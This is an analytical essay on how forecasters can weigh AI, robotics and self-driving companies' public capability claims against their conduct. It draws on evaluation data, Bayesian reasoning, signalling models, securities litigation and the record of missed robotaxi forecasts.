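# Company claims about AI capability compared with company conduct

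## What is being compared when a company's claims are set against its conduct?

Companies that build AI models, self-driving cars and robots make public claims about what their systems can do and when the next advance will come. Their conduct includes releasing or withholding products, hiring, spending and signing contracts. Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give each. Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* gives an example of the two differing. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put roughly even odds on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and 90% or more on its arrival within ten. Patel asked why, given that forecast, Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. Amodei replied that a company that bought enough for the faster timeline would go bankrupt if its forecast was off by a year.

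Anthropic's limited purchases might be a sign that Amodei privately doubts his predictions. They could also fit his own account, which is that he is fairly sure about AI's capabilities but much less sure how soon customers will pay for them. To choose between these explanations, a forecaster needs to know exactly what Amodei predicted and what Anthropic did, and how likely the same purchases would be under each explanation.

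### Statements and acts

The public statements are of four main kinds:

- A capability claim is about what a system can do now. Anthropic's statement that Claude, its AI model, writes 80% of the code its staff merge is one, and Rob Wiblin examines it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*
- A demonstration shows a system doing a task on an occasion the company picks. In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could check that argument line by line. A video of a robot folding shirts gives viewers much less to go on, since they cannot see how many attempts came before it or whether a person was steering.
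- A dated forecast names a capability or product and a time by which it will exist.
- A production target names a quantity and a date, such as so many robots a year. The company controls part of the outcome, because it can build the robots whether or not they do anything useful.

Dated forecasts cause the most confusion, because listeners often hear a bigger promise than the speaker made. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and at many of its customers, and that people had wrongly heard him say 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary. He placed several outcomes between those two, such as AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos. Many executives also forecast "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), loosely AI that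 matches people across most intellectual work, but its definition varies from company to company, as Axios noted in *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025). Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works autonomously for days or weeks.

Conduct covers a company's actions that bear on its claims: releasing a product, keeping a working system from general use or limiting who may use it (deployment restraint), hiring and firing, signing contracts, and capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and factories. Wiblin puts AI capex by the big technology companies at perhaps $600 billion in 2026. Some actions also reflect expectations about a particular time. Amodei said it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so an order placed today is based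 on a guess about demand a year or two from now.

Real events tend to mix these categories. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in the model's hacking ability, limited access to selected organisations, and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for the capability claim and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

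### From one success to wide use

"Our system can do this" may mean that the system has done the task once, that it does the task reliably, that customers can buy it, or that many people use it. An announcement often leaves open which of these the company means.

Tests by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, show the gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon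 much shorter. *BRIDGE*, a study from February 2026, estimated that the best models had a horizon of about two hours at 50% success and about 40 minutes at 80%. The best models have since moved well past both figures, and by July Wiblin described them as often completing software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data to compare repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. If each attempt were an independent toss of a weighted coin, about 60% of the model–task pairs would have given the same result every time. The actual share was 83%. So when a company shows one success on a task like these, it probably wasn't a lucky attempt. The greater risk is that the company chose a task its system can do, when the system would fail every time on another task of the same length.

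Repeated success under fixed conditions is only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to assess four aspects of an AI agent: whether it behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with reworded instructions and broken tools, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how much damage it does when it fails. One of the paper's measures scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, because its user knows what to expect. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose markedly, but overall reliability rose only a little.

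A small gain can matter a lot in a long task, though. If a job has twenty steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Wiblin gives a similar explanation for why programmers who had found AI agents too unreliable to use suddenly began handing them whole projects in late 2025.

A product can also reach customers before it is reliable. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis-prediction tool that the health-software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in effect gave away the answer during validation. Buyers often lack the information to catch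 such problems. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the fact sheets that AI vendors fill in for public agencies, found that key details about evaluation and system behaviour were frequently missing or vague.

Wide use is a further step, and it takes time even when the product works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They expect diffusion, the spread of a working technology through the economy, to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric power until they had redesigned their factories around it. The usage figures are now old, however. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year by May 2026, which is hard to explain if customers find the product useless.

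Amodei and Patel disagreed about what slow uptake means. Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model cannot do the job. He argued that an AI can read a company's whole message history in minutes, so it should be easier to bring in than a new employee, and firms hire all the time. Amodei answered that large firms need legal review, security clearance and a plan for thousands of staff, and adopt even an easy product months after start-ups do. Low usage is strong evidence against a capability claim if Patel is right, but rather weak evidence in the first year or two if Amodei is.

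### How much should a piece of evidence move a forecast?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes "heavily" and "rather little" precise. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged.

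Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a company's robot will be unloading lorries without human help within a year, and the chief executive then announces that it will. Suppose also that 95% of executives whose robots were going to succeed would make this announcement, as would 80% of those whose robots were going to fail (these numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so the announcement raises the odds of success from 1:4 to about 1.2:4, and the probability from 20% to about 23%.

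Suppose that instead of making an announcement, the company signs a contract to cover the warehouse's losses if the robot fails. Say 60% of companies with a working robot would sign, and 10% of the others. The ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, and the probability rises to 60%.

A company's silence can also be evidence. In the example, 5% of executives with a working robot would keep quiet, compared with 20% of those without one. This gives a ratio of one quarter, so silence lowers the probability of a working robot to about 6%. When nearly every company makes optimistic announcements, the absence of one can be much stronger evidence than the weak evidence an announcement provides.

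Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of evidence is valid only if each ratio is calculated taking the earlier evidence as given. For example, if the executive made the announcement because the company had just signed the contract, the announcement adds almost nothing to the evidence from the contract. Each ratio also applies only to a particular hypothesis. A video of the robot emptying one lorry is strong evidence that it has done so once, but very weak evidence that a thousand warehouses will be using it next year.

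Finding the percentages is the hard part in practice. Nobody knows what share of failing robot makers would have promised success, and the best guide is the record of earlier promises whose outcomes are now known.

### Executives, insiders and independent tests

People who follow AI disagree about whose evidence deserves most weight, and much of the disagreement is about likelihood ratios.

Many researchers discount executives' forecasts almost entirely. Fortune (2025) reported that they saw the industry's talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If an executive would predict success whether or not it was likely, the prediction has a likelihood ratio near 1. That is a good reason to ignore the prediction, but not to believe the opposite. Outside sceptics have also misjudged AI. In October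 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared the change in his profession to an earthquake.

The case for listening to insiders is that they have seen results nobody else has. OpenAI's geometry result, for example, came from a model the public could not use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a rare indication of how much can stay hidden. METR's evaluators had unusually deep access to Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. But METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too.

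Insiders can also misjudge AI's capability. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Anthropic reported that Mythos would have suggested a better research direction than its staff took in 64% of cases, but the sample included only cases the staff had already identified as mistakes. Wiblin notes that the figure was 20% in cases where staff thought they had chosen well, and that AI models did the judging.

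Others would put independent measurement ahead of both what companies say and what they do, because there are long series of test results that don't depend on anyone's sincerity. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines some 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than in the two years before. A forecaster who had extended these trends would have been less surprised by late 2025 than most commentators were.

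The measurements also have weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but they find that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR warns that its older set of tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had reached by the spring of 2026. METR introduced longer and more open-ended tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tests, models had to design evaluations that METR's staff could use. The staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains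 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Independent tests are not fully independent of the companies either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few firms, which can restrict what evaluators see and how much time they have. In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their laboratories, with employee-like privileges and access to models before release.

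## When should conduct count for more than words?

Economists estimate the percentages used in Bayes' rule by looking at the company's incentives, meaning what it gains if outsiders believe its claim and what it loses if the claim is false.

### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and is not bound by, and that listeners cannot check. An executive's remark on a podcast that useful robots are a year away is close to cheap talk. Such remarks can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the amount depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align.

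In *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, Wolitzky (2024) works through the simplest version of their model. Applied to a company, the model assumes that the company knows how advanced its product is, a number θ between 0 (nowhere near working) and 1 (ready to sell). Outsiders know only that every value of θ is equally likely. The company makes a statement, and outsiders form an estimate, a. They want to be right, so their loss is (θ − a)². The company wants them to overestimate by a fixed amount b, which everyone knows, so its loss is (θ + b − a)².

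The company has no incentive to report its exact number honestly. If outsiders believed whatever number it gave, it would report θ + b, and if they learned to subtract b, it would add another b. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that vaguer statements can stay honest because, when only a few are available, the next one up may exaggerate more than the company wants.

Suppose the company can say only "early" or "advanced", and says "advanced" when θ is above some cut c.

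1. Outsiders who hear "early" know that θ lies between 0 and c, and estimate the midpoint, c/2. Outsiders who hear "advanced" estimate (1 + c)/2.
2. A company exactly at the cut must find the two statements equally good, or companies just to one side of it would switch. It wants an estimate of c + b, so c + b must lie halfway between the two estimates on offer: c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4.
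3. Solving for c gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is 0.3. A company at 0.3 would like outsiders to believe 0.4, which is equally far from the two available estimates, 0.15 and 0.65. A company at 0.2 would like them to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does better by admitting that its product is at an early stage.

| Bias (b) | Cut | Share of companies saying "advanced" | Estimate after "early" | Estimate after "advanced" |
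|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 100% | none | 0.50 |

Before hearing anything, outsiders would estimate 0.5. Once the bias b reaches 1/4, every company says "advanced", so hearing it leaves the estimate at 0.5. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. Each band of values has to be 4b wider than the band below it, so three bands fit only if b is below 1/12.

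At b = 0.2, hearing "advanced" barely changes the estimate, while the rare "early" lowers it almost to zero. The silent executive in the lorry-unloading example shows the same asymmetry. Everyone knows the company is inclined to say "advanced", so outsiders can believe it when it admits to "early".

Most companies would like to seem somewhat further ahead than they are, but they have some reason not to exaggerate too much, because customers who believe far too much will buy the product, find that it doesn't work and want their money back. A start-up about to run out of cash may have no such reason, because it wants investors to think as highly of it as possible whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin give the equivalent example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post regardless of her ability, so what she says about her ability conveys nothing. Even when a company has a reason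 for restraint, listeners should not take much from the precision of its claims, since "by the end of next year" may mean little more than "advanced".

A seller's comparison of its own products can be more credible than its praise for them. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, but doesn't care which. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an AI company's statement that its new model is better at coding than at writing deserves more trust than its statement that the model is superb. This does not hold if the company earns more from one use than from the other.

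For any value of b, the model also has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore everything the company says, so the company has no reason to say anything informative. People who discount executives' forecasts entirely are acting like these listeners. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, and add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

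### Acts that cost more when the claim is false

If the applicant's words are worthless, she can do something that a less able applicant would not copy. The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in the 1970s, with education as the main example: a degree can reveal ability, even if the student learns nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier to get. For a company, Spence's condition is:

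cost of the act if the claim is true < gain from being believed < cost of the act if the claim is false

A hypothetical robot maker expects to sell $20 million worth of robots and offers a full refund on any that fail within a year. If the robots work, 5% come back and refunds cost $1 million, but if they don't, 80% come back and refunds cost $16 million. If buyers' trust in the offer brings in an extra $6 million of profit before refunds, only a maker with working robots will make the offer, so it is strong evidence that the robots work. But if that trust were worth $20 million, both kinds of maker would offer refunds, and buyers would learn nothing from the offer. A maker that expects to go bankrupt if its robots fail may not be deterred by the refunds either, since it would never pay them.

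High cost alone does not make a company's conduct evidence for its claims. A television advertisement for a robot costs the same whether or not the robot works, so it is evidence that the robot works only if makers of good robots have more to gain from advertising, for instance through repeat orders.

Most company statements fall between cheap talk and a costly signal, because false ones carry some penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. This cost is lowest when the sender tells the truth and rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. A parameter k scales the cost, and when k = 0 the message is cheap talk again.

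The effect is easiest to see if the penalty for exaggerating is k × (claim − truth)² and companies can claim as much as they like. For each small increase in its claim, a company then gains 2b and loses 2k times the amount by which it is already exaggerating. These are equal when the exaggeration reaches b/k, so the company stops there. With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, every company overstates by 0.2, outsiders subtract 0.2, and their estimates are correct. Outsiders would subtract 0.2 from an honest company's claim too, so a company has to exaggerate for them to estimate its capability correctly.

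There is a limit to how much a company can claim, and companies near that limit have little room to exaggerate. Kartik finds that weaker senders inflate their claims in ways listeners can decode, while the strongest cluster at the highest messages. This clustering shrinks as the deterrents to lying grow stronger. A forecaster who knows a company's record can therefore correct a moderate claim by the usual amount. But when several companies all say that their next system will transform the economy, the forecaster cannot tell from those statements which company is ahead.

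### What companies lose by being wrong

Companies are kept honest partly by concern for their reputation. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, model a firm that develops two products in succession and announces the quality of each before release, while customers decide whether to wait for it or buy a rival's. A firm with only one product always wants customers to wait, so its announcement is uninformative. With two products, the most innovative firms admit when the first is poor, because this honesty marks them out as innovative and customers will then wait for their next product. Less innovative firms lie about a poor first product. By the second product, no firm has a reputation left to protect, so announcements are uninformative again. An executive who thinks the next model or funding round will decide everything is in much the same position as a firm announcing its last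 product.

Investors also punish delay. Hendricks and Singhal studied 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products, and found that announcing the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan, in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, cite the result as a cost of late delivery. The figure probably overstates the cost of having made the promise, because some of the fall reflects bad news about the product that would have hurt the shares anyway, and the original announcement may have raised the price.

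Companies often deliver late despite these costs. Bayus, Jain and Rao looked at 123 important software products that companies announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47% arrived more than three months late. Wu and colleagues surveyed managers in computing and telecommunications about their most recent advance announcement. Of the 113 products, about 70% were late, by nine weeks on average and by a year at most. The response rate was only 16%, and managers with embarrassing delays may have been less willing to reply.

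Some of the lateness may have been deliberate. Bayus, Jain and Rao explain intentional vaporware, where a company announces a product it knows will be late, as a way to deter rivals from developing their own. Their model assumes that a false announcement harms the company, but deterring a competitor can outweigh that harm. Wu and colleagues' survey partly fits this explanation, because delays were longer when the company had made its announcement to pre-empt or answer a competitor. Delays were also longer for more innovative products, which is a reason to expect makers of robots and self-driving cars to be more than nine weeks late.

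### What US law lets companies say

Companies also risk lawsuits over what they say, and in the United States that risk depends heavily on the kind of statement. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which protects companies from shareholders' claims over a failed forecast if they published it with meaningful warnings. Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, meaning boasts too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

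In 2017 Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, made statements about the company's ability to produce 5,000 cars a week, and shareholders later sued. Factory staff had told Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Tesla. The law firm Davis Polk explains in *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* that the safe harbour for forward-looking statements covers such goals even when they rest on assumptions about present facts, and that disagreement inside a company is not enough to show intent to deceive.

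Other shareholders sued over what Tesla and Musk said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. Tesla's lawyers called the statements "corporate puffery", Electrek reported. A district judge dismissed the suit in September 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that the judge found that most of the statements were within the safe harbour, too general, or not false when Musk made them.

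In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. It classed at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing as opinions, so the shareholders had to show that Musk did not honestly believe them, and they had not. Tesla's repeated warnings that the technology was complex and still evolving also weakened the case for intent. The panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026 (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology*, 2026). By April, Tesla was seeking to dismiss another investor suit, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

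None of these rulings found that Musk's forecasts were reasonable or even sincere. The shareholders had to produce specific facts pointing to fraud before they could gather evidence through the court, and they failed to do so. These cases show that a US company faces very little legal consequence when a dated forecast with warnings attached fails, so k in Kartik's model is close to zero.

Statements about what a product can do now are riskier. California buyers are suing Tesla over its website's claim that cars sold since October 2016 have all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the buyers could not sue as a class, because they could not show that every buyer had seen the claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the ruling did not settle whether the claim was false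 and that the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full court to intervene. Ten years after the first of those cars went on sale, Tesla has still not had to defend the claim at a trial in this case.

The state regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), got further. In December 2025 it ruled that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge who heard the case accused Tesla of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using "Autopilot". Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California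 sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reported that Tesla complied and kept both licences. Tesla then asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the DMV's order, calling it "deeply flawed", as Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*.

Precise wording can also raise a company's legal risk. General Motors and Cruise, its former self-driving unit, described their cars both as "fully driverless" and as having reached "Level 4 autonomy", a category that the Society of Automotive Engineers defines. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing. In March 2025 a federal court in Michigan dismissed the shareholders' claims over the first but let those over the second go ahead, because it could not yet tell whether the cars had met the technical criteria. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*,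 contrast this with a suit against the software company GitLab, which won dismissal partly because it had kept saying "we believe" and "we think". They expect companies to respond with vaguer descriptions. If a company still commits to a technical standard, it takes a legal risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. That is some evidence for its claim, although Cruise took the same risk and was sued.

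The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has also concentrated on claims about existing products. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sells AI that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, had misled investors about how much of the work people were doing. It also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that contract workers manually completed the purchases that Nate attributed to AI. Pao and colleagues count 15 private securities suits over AI in 2024, up from seven in 2023, so the legal risk of making a false capability claim may be rising.

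### What an act reveals about belief

Executives' beliefs are hard to infer from their companies' conduct alone, because what a company does also depends on what it wants and what it is able to do. Their words are therefore still worth considering, even though forecasts are easy to make.

Suppose a robot factory costs $1 billion and will earn $4 billion if the robots work and nothing if they don't. A company that cares only about expected profit will build it if it thinks the chance of success is above 25%. Outsiders who see it being built learn only that the company's estimate is above 25%, not that it expects to succeed. If success were worth $20 billion, the threshold would be 5%, and a company could build while privately expecting to fail. Outsiders who don't know the payoff can't work out the threshold. A company that doesn't build may doubt that its robots will work, or it may have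 been unable to borrow the money. Even a confident company may hold back for fear of bankruptcy, which is Amodei's reason for Anthropic's limited purchases of computing power.

The Tesla shareholders ran into this problem when they offered Musk's sale of a large part of his available shares as a sign that he had known his statements were false. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that he had sold after the bad news came out and had needed cash to buy Twitter. Again with invented numbers, an executive who has lost faith in the product might sell in 60% of cases and one who still believes in it in 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. If both need billions for a takeover, the figures might be 95% and 90%. The ratio then falls to almost 1, and the sale is very weak evidence that the executive has lost faith.

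Missed deadlines are ambiguous too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, delays were longer where companies had competitive reasons to announce early, and also where departments coordinated badly or senior managers put less emphasis on punctuality. A company may miss a date because it never meant to meet it or because it was badly run. A forecaster who only wants to know when the next product will arrive can discount the new date either way.

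Companies can also stage acts when they know outsiders are watching. Kartik notes that the "message" in his model could equally be evidence that the sender has to submit and can falsify with some difficulty. Senders then exaggerate through the evidence as they would in words, and they do it more when faking is easier. A company can sign a non-binding letter of intent or run a pilot for a friendly customer at little expense. Some researchers compare managers' statements about AI ("AI talk") with the number of AI-skilled staff a company employs ("AI walk"). That comparison works while few investors trade on it, but if more do, companies will have a reason to give their existing programmers AI job titles. Acts are less likely to have been staged if a company took them before anyone was paying attention or tried to keep them quiet.

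## How did the promises of self-driving cars turn out?

Between 2015 and 2020, executives repeatedly predicted dates by which driverless cars would arrive. Almost all of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can now be checked. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, collected a set of them in March 2017. When he revisited the set in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023), all of the forecasts had been wrong so far, and he had seen executives walk some of them back.

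Brooks had long been a sceptic and chose the forecasts himself, so his set shows that the best-known company forecasts failed together, but not what share of all company forecasts fail. The table lists seven prominent forecasts from the period. The last comes from the encyclopedia article *Tesla Robotaxi*, and the others are public statements by the people and companies named.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Due | What existed then | Position in December 2026 |
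|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google's self-driving project, March 2015 | His team was committed to making sure that his son, then 11, would not need a driving licence | Late 2019 | A small service near Phoenix, mostly with staff in the cars | 7 years late so far |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | Driver assistance that needed constant supervision | Almost 9 years late so far in cars that customers own |
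| Baidu, June 2016 | Mass production of driverless cars within five years | 2021 | Public robotaxi rides, mostly with staff in the cars | At least a year late: first rides without staff aboard came in 2022 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals, working in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Rides in Miami with safety staff aboard | Abandoned in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | 2021 | Human drivers on nearly all rides | 5 years late so far |
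| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Test cars with staff in them | Abandoned in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | One million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None | 6 years late so far, with a fleet of well under 1% of that number |

These misses are much longer than the delays in Wu and colleagues' survey. Averaging them would be a mistake because the speakers promised different things. Baidu's date looks fairly good if the test is a first ride with no staff in the car. Zimmer's looks badly wrong because he forecast widespread adoption as well as a working car. He also expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.

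Companies that succeeded were about as likely to have announced a confident date as companies that failed, so the dates didn't help predict which would succeed. Urmson's project became Waymo, which now leads the US market, but his date was among the earliest to fail. Ford chose a later date and gave up. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (June 2026) described an outside index that ranked Waymo first and three Chinese companies, including Baidu, next. Someone who had read only the forecasts in 2017 would have had no reason to pick Waymo and Baidu over Ford and General Motors.

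### Who changed their minds, and when

Executives who lowered their forecasts were more informative. In April 2019 Jim Hackett, Ford's chief executive, told the Detroit Economic Club that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Ford still planned a car for 2021, but Hackett said its uses would be narrow and confined to mapped areas. That July, General Motors' Cruise announced that it would miss its 2019 target. Urmson had begun to hedge earlier, telling a conference in March 2016 that the wait might be anywhere from three to thirty years. By 2019 he was describing a gradual spread over decades.

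Musk forecast a million robotaxis in the same month as Hackett's admission. According to *Tesla Robotaxi*, Musk also said the cars would need no driver oversight by the second quarter of 2020. The two men were talking about the same problem, and Hackett's admission deserved more weight because it went against Ford's interest. It also came early enough to be useful, two years before Ford's deadline.

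Companies also changed what they promised. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that a "self-driving car" originally meant one that needed neither a driver on board nor a remote driver, and that people expected families to own them. The phrase now usually means a taxi service. Musk's plan in October 2016 fit the original meaning, with Tesla owners sending their own cars out to earn money as taxis. Tesla has since built its own taxi fleet, and its customers still have to supervise their cars. Scoring Musk on whether Tesla runs driverless cars would therefore give a different result from scoring him on what he told buyers.

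### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks also published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year. Most take the form "no earlier than". He wrote that driverless taxi services would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025 and 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (summer 2026), he counts five major cities with a Waymo service in 2025 and expects ten by the end of 2026. He has already marked the 50-city prediction as correct because he can't see Waymo going from ten cities to fifty in 2027.

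Brooks's record is far better than the executives', although his task was easier. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives before the stated date, so someone who thought driverless taxis were impossible would have scored just as well. The ten-city prediction is impressive because the real date came so soon after the one he named.

His scoring also depends on what counts as "driverless". He originally meant a car that no human helps, but Waymo's remote staff can give its cars guidance. He now counts services with remote help, but not ones with an employee in a front seat. Including remote help makes his 50-city prediction harder to get right, and it is still correct. But he had also predicted that no service in a major US city would let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo arguably does that already, and the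 prediction is correct only if remote help disqualifies its service.

Brooks was firmest about Tesla, writing in January 2026 that it had "put on a facade of being operational" and was not on the way to becoming a real service. He thought only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeeded in the United States. In the summer he still saw only those two companies in the market. Both judgements fitted the counts available at the time, but developments in the autumn went against them.

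### Tesla's robotaxis from June 2025 to May 2026

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. The first fleet had 10 to 12 Model Y cars, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and each carried a safety monitor, an employee who could stop the car. A month later, Hetzner (2025) reported in *‘Elon is gambling’* that the service had not grown and still needed its monitors.

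Musk then forecast 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and later said that the fleet would roughly double in December. Outsiders could not check the second statement because, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) pointed out, Tesla had never said how many cars it had. Volunteers noting licence plates had found 29. Three weeks later, Electrek reported that engineering student Ethan McKanna's tracker had found 32, with fewer than 10 working at any one time. The fleet may well have at least doubled since June, as Musk had suggested, but it was still about 6% of the size he had forecast.

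On 22 January 2026 Tesla announced that it had begun removing the monitors, but it had done so in only a few cars. An employee followed some of these in another vehicle and could still step in, so they were not fully driverless. Tesla started rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston on 18 April, with one car in each city, according to Particle.news' *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Reaches 25 Vehicles in Texas*. Across the three cities, the cars without monitors were in service less than 30% of the time.

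The number of cars without monitors did not rise steadily. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) treated the mid-May list of 39 as correcting the site's earlier, more pessimistic coverage. Two weeks later, EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) reported that only 20 of these cars had carried passengers in the seven days to 26 May, 14 of them in Austin.

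The first official figures came on 28 May, when a new Texas law required companies to register their automated vehicles. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported 42 for Tesla and 577 for Waymo. Until then, every number had come from Musk or from volunteers, and the volunteers' numbers were much closer to the official ones than Musk's.

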